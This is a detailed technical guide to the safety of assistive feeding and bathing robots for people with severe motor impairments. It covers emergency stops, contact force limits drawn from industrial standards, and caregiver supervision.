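| Hold still | The user can open their mouth, but a cough or spasm pushes them against the fork | The blade stays against skin that may move | Good if the cup is upright; a tilted cup keeps pouring |
| Move away | Good if the teeth are open and the path is straight | Good if the blade lifts straight off; sliding sideways may cut | May spill |
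| Go limp | The arm's weight may rest on the teeth or lip | The blade may slide down the face | The cup may tip or drop |
| Cut power | The arm may fall, lock or sag | The arm may fall, lock or sag | The arm may fall, lock or sag |

When the fork is in the user's mouth, the arm should stop pushing at once, yield when the user's head moves, and withdraw straight out once the teeth are open. Gordon and colleagues use much of this approach for users who need food placed inside the mouth. Their controller yields to contact, and the robot retracts after an intentional bite. Its spasm detector is tuned to miss fewer real spasms, even though this causes more false alarms. As a last resort, a weak point in the utensil holder is designed to break under excessive force and leave only a silicone tip in the mouth, though it has never had to break in use.

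When the user stops or pauses the robot during shaving, it should lift the razor straight off the skin and hold it still a few centimetres away. This assumes that the robot may hold a razor. Kinova tells JACO users not to handle cutting or very sharp tools, and Hello Robot tells Stretch users not to have the robot hold sharp objects.

If the user gives a stop command while the arm is bringing them an upright cup, the arm can hold still. Holding still is dangerous once the cup is tilted at the user's lips, because it keeps pouring into the mouth of someone whose cough may be weak. In that case, the arm should first turn the cup upright, then hold it there. Kinova's JACO arm has a drinking mode that rotates the hand around a point near the rim of a typical glass, and reversing that rotation would be one way to do this. The arm's Home function would not be suitable, because Kinova warns that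 it may turn the wrist and spill the drink.

The user should not have to choose among these responses, so one signal has to produce the right one at each stage of the task. This requires software to track the stage, and that software may be what has failed. A cautious design would add an independent circuit that halts the arm if the planned withdrawal does not finish in time. This fallback is safe only if the arm stays up without power. An unsupported JACO could fall on the user if its power were cut near their face. The same concern applies to the hardware switch that an experimenter keeps at hand when Gordon and colleagues' robot feeds someone who cannot move their head.

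### Starting again

After a reset, the robot should remain still until the user gives a separate command. Some machines move without one. When the operator of an Opentrons laboratory robot releases the emergency stop and confirms that the robot may resume, the moving frame returns to its home position. That is convenient over a bench, but an arm returning to its home position from beside someone's head could hit them.

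The user may be unable to reset the stop button. Many emergency-stop buttons, including that one, latch when pressed and have to be twisted to release. A person who can press one with their cheek probably cannot twist it, and would have to wait for help with the arm still in front of their face. Stretch's method, a tap to stop and a long press to restart, would be easier to adapt to a user's switch, but a clench lasting more than two seconds would then restart the robot. Using a different signal to restart, or requiring confirmation on the screen, avoids this.

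Nanavati and colleagues compared eight feeding robots. Users could stop all of them, but two of the wheelchair-mounted research systems did not let users restart the motion. Users who need a helper to restart the robot after every stop have a reason to put off stopping it.

A learned policy needs extra care when resuming after a stop because the scene may have changed. The policy in *VoiceGuard*, like many recent policies, outputs actions in batches, and any left over from before the stop would aim at where the cup or the mouth used to be. The controller should discard these actions and observe the user again. After a stop near the face, it is also safer for the robot to first move slowly away from the user and to ask before approaching again.

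### Testing the stop before each session

Manufacturers already recommend checks at start-up. Franka Emika (2018) includes an emergency stop test in the steps for starting its Panda arm, and Kinova advises a quick routine check each time the robot starts. Hello Robot's *Robot Overview* gives a single command that checks Stretch's hardware and software. A software check cannot show that the current user can reach the switch from their current position. The researcher's failed button press in the first ADA study is another reason to test the full sequence, from the person's movement until the arm stops moving.

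A test might take two or three minutes:

1. Put the user in the position they will use for the session, with the screen, switches and any breathing equipment in place.
2. Hold the robot's tool where it will be during the task, but at a safe distance, and ask the user whether they can still see and signal.
3. Move the arm slowly away from the user, have the user stop it without help, and record the time and distance it takes to halt.
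4. Release the switch and reset the stop. The arm should not move after either action.
5. Unplug or switch off the stop device while the arm is moving in clear space. The arm should halt by itself.

A helper should repeat the test whenever the user moves between bed and wheelchair or someone remounts the switch. The helper should test a voice stop with the television on if it will be on during the meal. Phones and routers should also be running during the test, because Kinova warns that radio interference can halt a JACO for ten seconds. Kinova advises against turning on mobile phones while the arm is on, but several ADA users controlled the robot from a phone.

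One successful test is weak evidence of how often the stop fails, but a record of 300 successes in a row, which takes 100 days with a test at each of three daily meals, would suggest a failure rate below about 1% under test conditions. For a user with ALS, a gradual rise in the recorded stopping time may show that they need a different switch before the present one stops working. If a test fails, the robot should stay away from the user's body until someone has fixed the cause and the user has passed the test again.

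## Setting contact limits for someone who cannot pull away

Even a stop that passes its daily test takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and by then the robot may already be touching the user. Someone who cannot pull away stays in contact until the arm retreats. The designer must therefore decide in advance how hard the robot may press on each part of the body, and for how long. Most published limits were developed for factories, where robots are expected to bump into healthy workers.

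### How the industrial limits work

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people. In one of its four modes, power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person if the force and pressure stay below a limit for that part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits to two main sources. One is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 body sites of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The other is a set of recommendations from Germany's accident insurers, which added earlier measurements and criteria for a low risk of minor injury.

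Both sources deal with quasi-static contact, which is slow, sustained pressing. For transient contact, a knock lasting less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m*_R and approaches at speed *v* relative to the person. The body part has an effective mass *m*_H, and its soft tissue acts as a spring of stiffness *k*. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of ½μ*v*², where μ is the reduced mass of the pair:

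μ = *m*_R *m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H).

A spring under a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal at the force limit gives the highest safe speed:

*v*_max = *F*_max / √(μ*k*).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for 12 body regions. The face has the lowest force limit, at 65 N, with a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. The specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it carries.

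Suppose a feeding arm has 4 kg of moving parts and carries half a kilogram of fork, sensor and food. Its effective mass is then 2.5 kg, the reduced mass is 1.59 kg, and

*v*_max = 65 / √(1.59 × 75,000) ≈ 0.19 metres per second.

The ADA robot's initial approach speed of 0.1 metres per second is about half that. The calculation uses the limit for sustained contact. Doubling that limit for a brief knock would double the permitted speed, which would be hard to justify for contact with someone's face.

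### When the head cannot recoil

In this calculation the head absorbs part of the blow by moving backwards. A head that already rests against a headrest cannot do so. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating an immobilised body part as if its mass were infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's own effective mass. For the same arm and face,

*v*_max = 65 / √(2.5 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 metres per second.

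The headrest therefore lowers the speed limit by 20%. The reduction grows with the robot's mass, because the limit for a held body part is the limit for a free one multiplied by √(*m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H)). The table gives three cases, all using the limits for sustained contact. The heavier robot has an effective mass of 20 kg, which might represent a mobile manipulator while its base is driving.

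| Contact | Speed limit if the body part can recoil | Speed limit if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Face, 2.5 kg arm | 19 cm/s | 15 cm/s |
| Face, 20 kg robot | 12 cm/s | 5 cm/s |
| Forearm, 2.5 kg arm | 76 cm/s | 51 cm/s |

A designer following the industrial rules might also double the force limit for the forearm, assuming that contact would be brief, which would allow a speed of 152 cm/s. But if the user cannot lift their forearm off an armrest, the robot may pin it there. The doubling is then unjustified, and the speed limit falls to 51 cm/s, a third of the industrial figure.

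ISO/TS 15066 assigns thighs, knees and lower legs the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a standing worker cannot pull them back. It has no separate formula for a body part that is held in place, but for a user with quadriplegia, the same reasoning applies to almost any body part resting on a bed or chair.

Spasms add to the danger because *v* is the relative speed. If a user's unsupported head jerks forward at 30 cm/s into the stationary 2.5 kg arm, the model predicts a peak force of 104 N, well above the 65 N limit. The force would be higher if the arm held its position rigidly. Even a slow robot therefore needs to yield when the user moves into it, or keep its distance.

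The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's mass. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification's rule is often too cautious but can underestimate the effective mass in some arm positions, which makes the calculated speed too high. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so a factory robot can move faster within the limits. An assistive robot could use the same technique to hit more gently at the same speed. A deployer should measure collision force on a test device instead of relying on the calculation.

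### What a pain limit assumes

The volunteers in Mainz felt the probe, recognised the pain and reported it. Limits based on their answers suit people who would respond the same way to a robot, because pain usually begins before healthy tissue is damaged and leads people to move away. This protection can fail in several ways for someone with a severe motor impairment.

Many people with ALS feel pain normally but cannot move or call out. The published force at which pain begins may still be about right for them, but contact at that force could go on hurting until someone notices, so a limit that is acceptable for half a second may be unacceptable for ten minutes.

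Where a spinal cord injury has removed all feeling, a pain limit has no direct meaning, since no force would hurt. The tissue is also often weaker than a healthy volunteer's, so the published limit might not protect it. Bones that no longer carry weight lose mineral, especially in the legs, and can break under loads that healthy bones withstand. The industrial table allows 220 N on the thigh and 130 N on the lower leg, with no adjustment for thinned bone. A user without feeling might not notice the fracture.

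Duration matters as well as force. A pressure injury, or pressure sore, develops when sustained pressure restricts blood flow to the skin and underlying tissue, often over a bone. Most people prevent this by shifting their weight without thinking. Someone who can neither feel the pressure nor move depends on other people to relieve it.

Even a small force could stop blood flow in the skin if it presses on a small enough area. If a robot's elbow presses on a numb forearm with 4 N over one square centimetre, the pressure is 40 kilopascals, or 300 millimetres of mercury, which is more than twice a typical systolic blood pressure. This contact would easily pass the industrial test, since the forearm limit is 160 N and does not fall as the contact goes on.

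Contact that does little damage to tissue can still set off autonomic dysreflexia. No force table can rule this out, because the danger comes from the body's response rather than the force. For example, a robot pulling on a catheter tube might trigger it while pressing on the skin with almost no force.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) concludes that acceptable limits depend on the user and the context, and that the severity of an injury depends partly on the person's ability to recoil. It gives the example of a robot working near a premature infant's head or airway, which would need evidence specific to that patient group. It also notes that clamping and contact with sharp objects or tools require criteria beyond those for blunt impact. All these complications can arise when a robot feeds someone with a fork while their head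 is in a headrest.

### The gap between the standards

ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, a full international standard for the safety of industrial robot applications. The industrial contact limits are in Annex M, and Zanella and colleagues report that they are unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements. The standard assumes a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults.

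The published scope confirms that the standard was not meant for assistive robots. ISO (2025) excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person, and "prosthetics and other aids for the physically impaired". It also excludes service robots open to the public, household consumer products, and the lifting or transporting of people. A manufacturer can still use the standard's numbers, but it cannot argue that complying with ISO 10218-2 makes a feeding robot safe for a user with quadriplegia.

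ISO 13482:2014, the standard for personal care robots, is a closer match. ISO (2014) intended it for robots that improve the quality of life of users "irrespective of age or capability", including robots that touch people. However, it does not apply to medical devices, so it excludes an arm sold as one. According to the standard's abstract, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. A designer can therefore use the standard to identify hazards and plan protective measures, but has to find numerical limits elsewhere.

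The second edition of ISO 13482, which will cover service robots more broadly, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO does not appear to have published it by early December. It will not be intended for medical applications either. ISO 25874, a standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in April 2026. It describes service robots as usable by people of any age or ability.

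### Force thresholds on feeding robots

With no suitable table of limits, developers of feeding robots have set their own. The ADA robot measures force with a sensor in the fork assembly and aborts the current motion if the force exceeds a threshold. Nanavati and colleagues set this threshold at 1 N while the fork approaches the face, about 50 N while it picks up food, and 4 N at other times. One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple and less than 2% of the industrial limit for the face.

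The low threshold makes sense because the industrial figure is a poor guide to contact with a fork. Zanella and colleagues explain that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of up to one square centimetre, and that the permitted force and speed change in proportion to the area. If the tips of a fork touched the skin over 0.05 square centimetres, the force limit would fall from 65 N to about 3 N, and the speed limit for the held head from 15 cm/s to less than 1 cm/s. These figures assume blunt contact, so they may still be too high for the points of a fork.

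A force threshold limits how long the arm keeps pushing, but it may do little to reduce the initial impact. If the example arm hits a held face at ADA's 10 cm/s, the model predicts that the force passes 1 N within a fifth of a millisecond and peaks at about 43 N roughly 9 milliseconds after contact. Few arms could detect the contact and stop before that peak. The real peak would probably be lower because the fork and the arm's joints flex. To keep the predicted peak below 1 N by speed alone, the arm would have to move at about 2 mm/s and would take more than two minutes to cover the last 30 cm to the mouth. A lighter arm and a flexible utensil are more practical ways to reduce the impact.

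Skewering a carrot takes far more force than is safe at the mouth, so the robot needs a higher force threshold at the plate. But if a software fault left that 50 N threshold active as the fork moved toward the face, the arm could press the fork into the user's cheek without aborting. The controller should therefore allow the 50 N threshold only while the fork's measured position is near the plate, whatever stage the task software reports.

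Contact can continue after the robot aborts a motion. A robot arm that stops at 4 N and holds its position may keep pressing with nearly 4 N, which matters much more to someone with a numb forearm underneath than to someone who can pull back. ADA's sensor also measures only the load on the fork. The motion planner keeps the rest of the arm away from a modelled shape around the user and wheelchair, but if the robot's elbow rested on the user's arm, the fork sensor might not detect it.

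### Feeding inside the mouth

ADA stops in front of the mouth, so the user has to lean forward to take the bite. Users who cannot lean forward need the robot to put the food inside their mouth. Contact is unavoidable there, and a low force threshold would interrupt nearly every bite. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) presented an early robot for these users, with an extra wrist-like joint that responds to force. In a study with 11 participants, it received the highest comfort and safety ratings of the robotic methods for feeding inside the mouth.

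*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) goes further by making the robot's response depend on the kind of contact. The robot distinguishes an accidental collision outside the mouth, a tongue guiding the utensil, a spasm and a deliberate bite. The training examples came from six people without mobility limitations, who each performed 512 interactions. At each contact, a learned classifier examines 100 milliseconds of force readings and camera data. The robot then selects one of two controllers, both of which yield to pressure. One moves the utensil towards a target, such as out of the mouth after a bite. The other tries to minimise the contact force, which suits spasms and guidance by the tongue.

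Two cameras on the robot's wrist track the mouth, because the utensil blocks a single camera's view. In a test on images of two people, the average error was 3.7 mm, compared with 83 and 110 mm for methods from earlier feeding robots. The system updates the mouth's position five to ten times a second. Earlier robots that placed food inside the mouth located it only once, so users had to keep still throughout the transfer.

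The robot fed 13 people with various medical conditions who all needed help with eating, and they described it as comfortable and safe. This is some of the most relevant evidence on contact limits, because it comes from the intended users and involves contact inside the mouth. It does not establish a safe force, since comfort ratings cannot reveal rare injuries. People without mobility limitations acted out the spasms in the training data, and a real spasm may be faster or stronger. The classifier also needs a tenth of a second to recognise a spasm. A head moving at 30 cm/s covers 3 cm in that time, so the utensil and the controller have to be gentle enough even before the classifier recognises the spasm.

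### Touch preferences and whole-arm contact

Bathing and dressing involve more of the body than feeding does. A robot that reaches across someone to wash an arm may press on their chest and shoulder at once, and relieving one contact can increase another. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed a method for deciding which contact to relieve first. They began by surveying 98 people aged 32 to 77, many with mobility limitations or disabilities, about where a robot might touch them. For functional help, respondents most often accepted contact on the arms, hands and back.

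The researchers combined these answers with published pain limits to estimate a comfort limit for each body part *b*:

*f*_max(*b*) = 0.7 × *f*_pain(*b*) × *S*_r.

Here *f*_pain(*b*) is the pain limit, and *S*_r is how often respondents chose that body part divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If a part has a pain limit of 100 N and respondents chose it half as often as the most popular part, its comfort limit is 0.7 × 100 × 0.5 = 35 N. The formula is a reasonable starting point for users with normal feeling, but it mixes where people accept contact with how much force they accept there. Someone may be happy to have a hand on their forearm but still want it to press very lightly.

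During the task, users can report discomfort in ordinary words. For example, the robot interprets "my stomach hurts a bit" as a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. It moves away, tests new contact priorities on a simulated copy of the user, and then resumes, which spares the user most of the trial and error. The robot follows these priorities strictly, relieving a lower-priority contact only with movements that do not disturb higher-priority ones. Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the method in a bed-bathing task, and seven preferred it to a simpler rule that ranked contacts by how far each exceeded its limit.

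The method depends on the user being able to feel discomfort and report it. A user with a complete spinal cord injury will never complain about a numb hip, but their complaints about the shoulder will raise the shoulder's priority. The robot might then learn to protect the shoulder by shifting more of the load onto the hip. The method also penalises forces above the comfort limits, but for a numb part those limits are estimates based on pain. A safer version would give numb areas a fixed limit and a high priority that feedback could not lower.

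*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of robotic bathing to test how much the choice of contact limit affects whether a robot seems ready for use. The simulated person has soft tissue and joints that move passively under pressure. To make the tissue realistic, the researchers pushed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a care-training manikin and adjusted the simulation to match the measured forces.

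Each method attempted seven tasks, such as touching, pushing or scrubbing the forearm, 20 times each. A run counted as safe only if the robot touched the correct region and the peak force stayed below 35% of a published pain limit. That threshold was 35 N on the forearm and upper arm and 21 N on the abdomen. The most successful method used a language model to choose among pre-programmed movements. It completed 102 of its 140 runs (72.9%), but only 79 (56.4% of all runs) also counted as safe. The table shows how that result changes with the limit.

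| Limit as a share of the pain limit | Forearm limit | Abdomen limit | Runs both successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 N | 12 N | 35.0% |
| 35% | 35 N | 21 N | 56.4% |
| 70% | 70 N | 42 N | 71.4% |
| 100% | 100 N | 60 N | 72.1% |

The safety test rules out almost none of the robot's successes at the full pain limit, but about half of them at a fifth of that limit. A manufacturer that reports results at only one limit could make the same robot look ready or unready, so a deployer should ask for results at several limits, including the one chosen for the actual user.

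A second method, which plans movements from a map of preferred positions, had a median peak force of only 1.5 N but completed just 27.9% of the runs, mostly because it pressed too weakly to push or scrub. The third, π0.5, is a general-purpose learned policy that had no training for this task. It completed one run, and all 30 of its recorded contacts were on the wrong part of the body, with a median peak force of about 15 N. This is little evidence of how a policy trained for bathing would perform, but it shows why the robot needs a contact limit for every part of the body it could reach, not only the intended site.

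These results come from a simulation based on a manikin, so they cannot show which forces are safe for a person. The benchmark also checks peak force but not how long contact lasts, so it would not detect the kind of prolonged contact that causes a pressure injury.

### Setting a limit for one person, body site and duration

A deployer can set a contact limit for a particular person with quadriplegia step by step, working with the user and a clinician who knows them. No published table gives such a limit. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

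1. **Map the body.** For each site the robot could reach, the clinician records whether the user can feel touch and pain there, whether they can move the part away, and whether the skin or bone is fragile. The map should also show tubes, catheters, wounds and supports such as a headrest, and record whether the user is at risk of autonomic dysreflexia.

2. **List every possible contact.** The list should include accidental contact with the arm's elbow or base as well as planned contact with the tool. For each one, the designer estimates the contact area and how long it could last if the robot stopped there and nobody came to help.

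3. **Calculate a ceiling.** For blunt contact, the designer can start from the industrial force limit without doubling it, reduce it if the contact area is small, and calculate the speed with the body part held in place. The result is an upper bound, which the later steps can only lower. For a fork, razor or other sharp tool, the calculation does not give a valid limit.

4. **Find out what the task needs.** The developer measures the force needed to wipe a manikin's arm or place a spoon at its lips, and sets the threshold slightly above that. If a task needs 5 N, there is no reason to permit 50 N because a healthy volunteer could tolerate it.

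5. **Treat numb sites separately.** Where the user cannot feel, the default should be no contact at all. If the task requires some, as bathing does, the clinician sets a maximum pressure and a maximum time, and a helper checks the skin afterwards. For a user at risk of autonomic dysreflexia, someone who knows the signs and how to respond should be available.

6. **Let the user lower the limits where they can feel.** Trials should start well below the calculated ceiling and increase only when the user explicitly agrees. Silence should never raise a limit.

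7. **Test the finished robot.** The developer measures forces on an instrumented manikin with its head held in the user's own headrest, including sudden head movements towards the tool. Pagliarani and colleagues express the result as a margin, 1 − *F*/*F*_max, where *F* is the measured force. With a limit of 4 N, a contact of 3 N leaves a margin of 0.25, and one of 5 N gives −0.25. The lowest margin matters more than the average, because a single spike can injure someone.

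The time limit needs its own enforcement mechanism. A program can start a timer when contact begins and move the arm away when the time runs out, even if the force has stayed low. This requires sensors wherever the arm might touch the user, such as the distributed touch sensors on the arm that Madan and colleagues used. If the arm has a sensor only at the fork, it is safer to keep the rest of the arm where it cannot touch the user.

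The table shows a possible result for a user with a complete C4 injury who eats in a wheelchair with their head in a headrest. The figures are starting points for discussion with a clinician, not medical recommendations.

| Site | What the user can do | Permitted contact | Force threshold | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | Feels touch; turns head slightly | Fork or spoon during a bite | 1 N on approach | A few seconds |
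| Eyes | Feels touch; can blink | None | Not applicable; the robot keeps clear | None |
| Forearm on the armrest | Neither feels nor moves it | None planned | The lowest force the sensors reliably detect | The arm retreats at once, and a helper checks the skin |

The limits need reviewing after any change in the user's skin, posture, medication or equipment, and at regular intervals if the user has ALS. A new pressure sore on the forearm would change the map even if the robot had not caused it. The force tests need repeating for each new version of the policy, because the robot may approach the same site faster or from a different angle.

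## Relying on a caregiver as supervisor

Even with careful contact limits, somebody has to check numb skin after the robot touches it, straighten a crooked fork and press a run-stop that the user cannot reach. At home, that is usually a family member or a paid caregiver. Either can be a good substitute supervisor for part of the day, but the household often wanted the robot so that this person could have time off.

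### What the role demands

A caregiver who supervises a learned robot has to be awake, alert and close enough to reach the stop whenever the robot can move near the user, so a live-in caregiver asleep down the hall is not enough. The caregiver also needs to know what the arm does after a stop, because if a JACO loses power near the user's face, someone has to support its wrist by hand. If the arm stops in a bad place, someone has to steer or push it away.

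The robot's software can stop a caregiver from taking over. *Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders* (Ranganeni, 2024) describes a web interface for Stretch that accepts one operator at a time and rejects anyone else. If the user is driving the robot from a laptop, a caregiver who opens the interface on a phone cannot steer until the user closes the browser. Pressing the run-stop on the robot's head would still halt it. The user and caregiver should practise this handover on their own devices before anyone relies on it.

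The caregiver also has to know the user. *SPARCS* (2022) describes a man who lost his speech and the use of his limbs after a brain stem stroke. He turns towards his caregiver when he wants a bite, and solid food has to go near his lower left molar because his tongue moves so little. Untrained people find it extremely hard to help him. A stranger covering a shift might press the run-stop quickly but still mistake that turn of the head for an attempt to get away. His helpers also differ physically. His paid caregiver is tall and muscular and lifts his limbs easily to dress him, while his partner is small and has to dress him another way. A deployer who relies on helpers to push a jammed robot arm aside should check that each of them can do it.

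### What caregivers did while a robot fed Ko

Three caregivers took part in the five-day trial of the ADA feeding robot in Jonathan Ko's home. All knew his wheelchair, ceiling lift and mouth joystick, but one, who had worked with him for seven years, was not at all familiar with robots. According to Nanavati and colleagues, a caregiver was scheduled to be present throughout nine of the ten meals, and the live-in caregiver looked in on the tenth.

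One caregiver said she checked whether the robot had dropped anything, handed Ko a napkin, refilled his plate, and watched the film while he chewed. She also did laundry during a meal, which met one of the goals Ko had set for the week. Another time, a caregiver put a cap on Ko's head because light reflecting off his forehead was interfering with the face detector.

Ko could wait a minute for any of this help. That fits the occupational therapist's rating, which rose from "dependent" to "supervision". On the Medicare scale, "supervision" means only that a caregiver is on standby. In robot learning, the supervisor watches the movements and can stop them, so a caregiver who is loading a washing machine can be on standby but cannot supervise the robot.

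During the trial, the researchers watched the robot. One monitored the software and one or two others took notes. Under the study's safety rules, any researcher could step in if Ko asked or seemed distressed, or if the robot did something unexpected or dangerous, and they could shut down the software or cut the power. The laundry is therefore good evidence that a caregiver can do other work while somebody else watches the robot, but the trial did not test whether she could have done so with nobody else there.

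### Attention fades when the robot works well

Watching a machine that rarely fails can be difficult. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions. Most of them steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant system were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than people using the variable one. But people whose only task was monitoring did it very well, whatever the system's reliability.

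A caregiver who only watches may therefore do well for half an hour. One who is also cooking or folding sheets is in a situation closer to that of the people flying the simulator, and may not be facing the robot. The length of a session also matters. Meals in the first ADA study lasted up to 57 minutes, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts lapse as well as novices, and that lapses are more likely with highly reliable systems.

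Suppose a feeding robot misdirects the fork once in 1,000 approaches, and the user eats 25 bites at each of three daily meals. The caregiver would see one bad approach about every 13 days. If the developer made the robot ten times more reliable, the gap between errors would grow to more than four months. The user would be much safer overall, but the caregiver would probably be less ready for an error.

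Small, visible failures may make caregivers more attentive, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants caught more hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent had got something right in between. If caregivers behave the same way, a dropped piece of broccoli would make them watch the next bite more closely, but the effect would shrink once a bite went well.

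### The time the robot should have freed

Constantly watching a robot do a job can take a caregiver longer than doing it by hand. Nanavati and colleagues analysed a video of a caregiver feeding Tyler Schrenk, who helped design ADA. Each bite took one to three seconds to deliver and about 15 seconds to chew, and the next was ready when he finished. At that pace, 30 bites would take about nine minutes. One participant in the first ADA study took 57 minutes to eat 30 bites with the robot, so a caregiver watching the whole meal would have spent about six times as long as feeding him by hand. The comparison is rough, because the robot meal included conversation and some users feel pressured by a caregiver's speed. Even so, few households would accept that much extra time three times a day.

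*Designing for Caregiving* (2022) distinguishes a caregiver's tasks from the emotional toll of doing them. A caregiver who has to watch the robot full-time swaps one task for a longer one, and may still worry. Henry Evans told Ranganeni that however much a device helps the patient, people will not use it regularly unless it takes the caregiver no time and makes the caregiver's life a lot easier. Ko expected his own caregivers to give up on the robot and feed him themselves if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

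The user also loses the freedom to use the robot whenever they like and at their own pace. Ko said that if the researchers had not been there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. Evans told Padmanabha and colleagues that he would be happy to have the robot stand next to him all day, ready to scratch an itch or hold a towel to his mouth. Nobody can watch it all day, and if someone has to be present whenever the robot scratches an itch, that person could scratch it instead.

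### When the caregiver also has disabilities

Some households have no fully able caregiver. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report from May, describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair and says they both have physical, cognitive and emotional disabilities. She turned to robots after struggling to recruit enough home care workers.

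A university laboratory runs a Stretch 4 in Brian and Brenda's apartment. It mainly reminds Brian to exercise, eat, drink, take his medicine and wash. Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for long. Now she goes to the shop herself, or out to play mahjong, and trusts the robot to take care of him.

That is a real benefit, and leaving the robot unwatched is a modest risk while it only talks and shows videos. Brian can stand up and walk away from it. The case is not evidence that a robot could feed or wash someone with quadriplegia while the caregiver is out. If the laboratory gave this robot a task that involved touching Brian, Brenda would have to be home, and she might struggle to reach the run-stop on its head from her wheelchair. A deployer should assess the caregiver's reach, strength, eyesight and memory as carefully as the user's, and ask how many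 hours a week the caregiver can supervise.

Nine of the 26 occupational therapists whom Ranganeni interviewed or surveyed said that before prescribing a device, they consider whether the client has family or caregivers to set it up and maintain it. Supervising a learned robot requires more of those people than maintaining a device does.

### When the user and the caregiver disagree

A caregiver who can stop the robot can also stop it when the user wants to continue. For example, the caregiver might stop a meal after the fork bumps the user's lip, even though the user felt the bump, knows it was harmless, and is still hungry. But the caregiver may have seen the robot's elbow resting on the user's forearm, where the user has no feeling.

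*A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with five people in an assisted-living community who needed help with eating. One said that caregivers sometimes hurry, and hoped that a robot "would adjust more to our time". Another said that he felt like a child when someone fed him. They had seen the robot only on video, so their complaints were about human helpers. Ko, who had used a feeding robot for a week, said that he sometimes dislikes how people feed him, and that it was "weirdly empowering" to eat his own way, even if it took three times as long. None of them was describing a caregiver who stopped the robot against their wishes, but their remarks suggest that a needless stop would take away the control that the robot gave them, as well as letting their food go cold.

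The caregiver also has reasons to want some control over the robot, since they may have to answer for an injury and may have other work to do. One workable rule is that anybody may pause the robot immediately, without asking, and the user then decides whether it resumes. A mistaken pause delays the task by a few seconds. If the user cannot speak, the caregiver can ask a yes-or-no question after the pause instead of guessing from the user's expression.

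The user, the caregiver and a clinician can agree on exceptions beforehand. Obvious examples are choking, contact with numb skin and signs of autonomic dysreflexia. After any of these, the arm should stay away from the user until the caregiver has checked them. A caregiver may also decline to continue supervising, in which case the robot should switch to tasks that need less supervision, and the user keeps the final say over those tasks.

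The rule depends on the user being able to judge the risk, so it would need to change for someone with dementia like Brian Marquis's. It can also fail gradually if a nervous caregiver pauses the robot at every second bite. A log of who paused the robot, and whether the user then resumed it, would reveal this problem. The developer needs the same log to separate the caregiver's pauses from the user's before training on either.

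### Three arrangements that can work

The caregiver's distance and other activities limit what the robot may safely do. The times below are estimates, so a deployer has to replace them with measurements.

| Arrangement | Likely time to stop the robot | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, watching, with the stop in hand | 1–2 seconds | Feeding, wiping the face, bathing |
| Within call, elsewhere in the home | 15–60 seconds | Scratching or wiping that the user steers with a soft tool; feeding that stops short of the mouth, for a user who swallows safely and can raise a silent alarm |
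| Alarm only, with the caregiver out or asleep | Several minutes or longer | Reminders, closing blinds, fetching things to a table, all with the arm unable to touch the user |

Even in the first arrangement, the robot must move slowly. If the caregiver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the fork stays within the earlier 5 cm allowance only if it covers the last 30 cm at about 3 cm per second, which takes nine seconds. Thirty such approaches add up to four and a half minutes. The robot could therefore chime before each approach and keep the fork well away from the face until the caregiver presses a button to show that they are watching. The caregiver would still have to stay in the room, but could read or eat between approaches.

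A caregiver within call cannot stop a movement in time and can only deal with what follows. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state without the caregiver's help, and the user has to be able to wait in that state for a minute. Ko's laundry meal came close to this arrangement, with a robot that stopped in front of his mouth and aborted at light contact. Choking limits how far away the caregiver can be during feeding, because a person who is choking cannot call out and has only minutes to get help. Experts surveyed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted the robot to detect choking and notify someone. Until a deployer has shown that such an alarm works for the particular user, anyone with a weak cough or trouble swallowing should have a caregiver in the room at meals.

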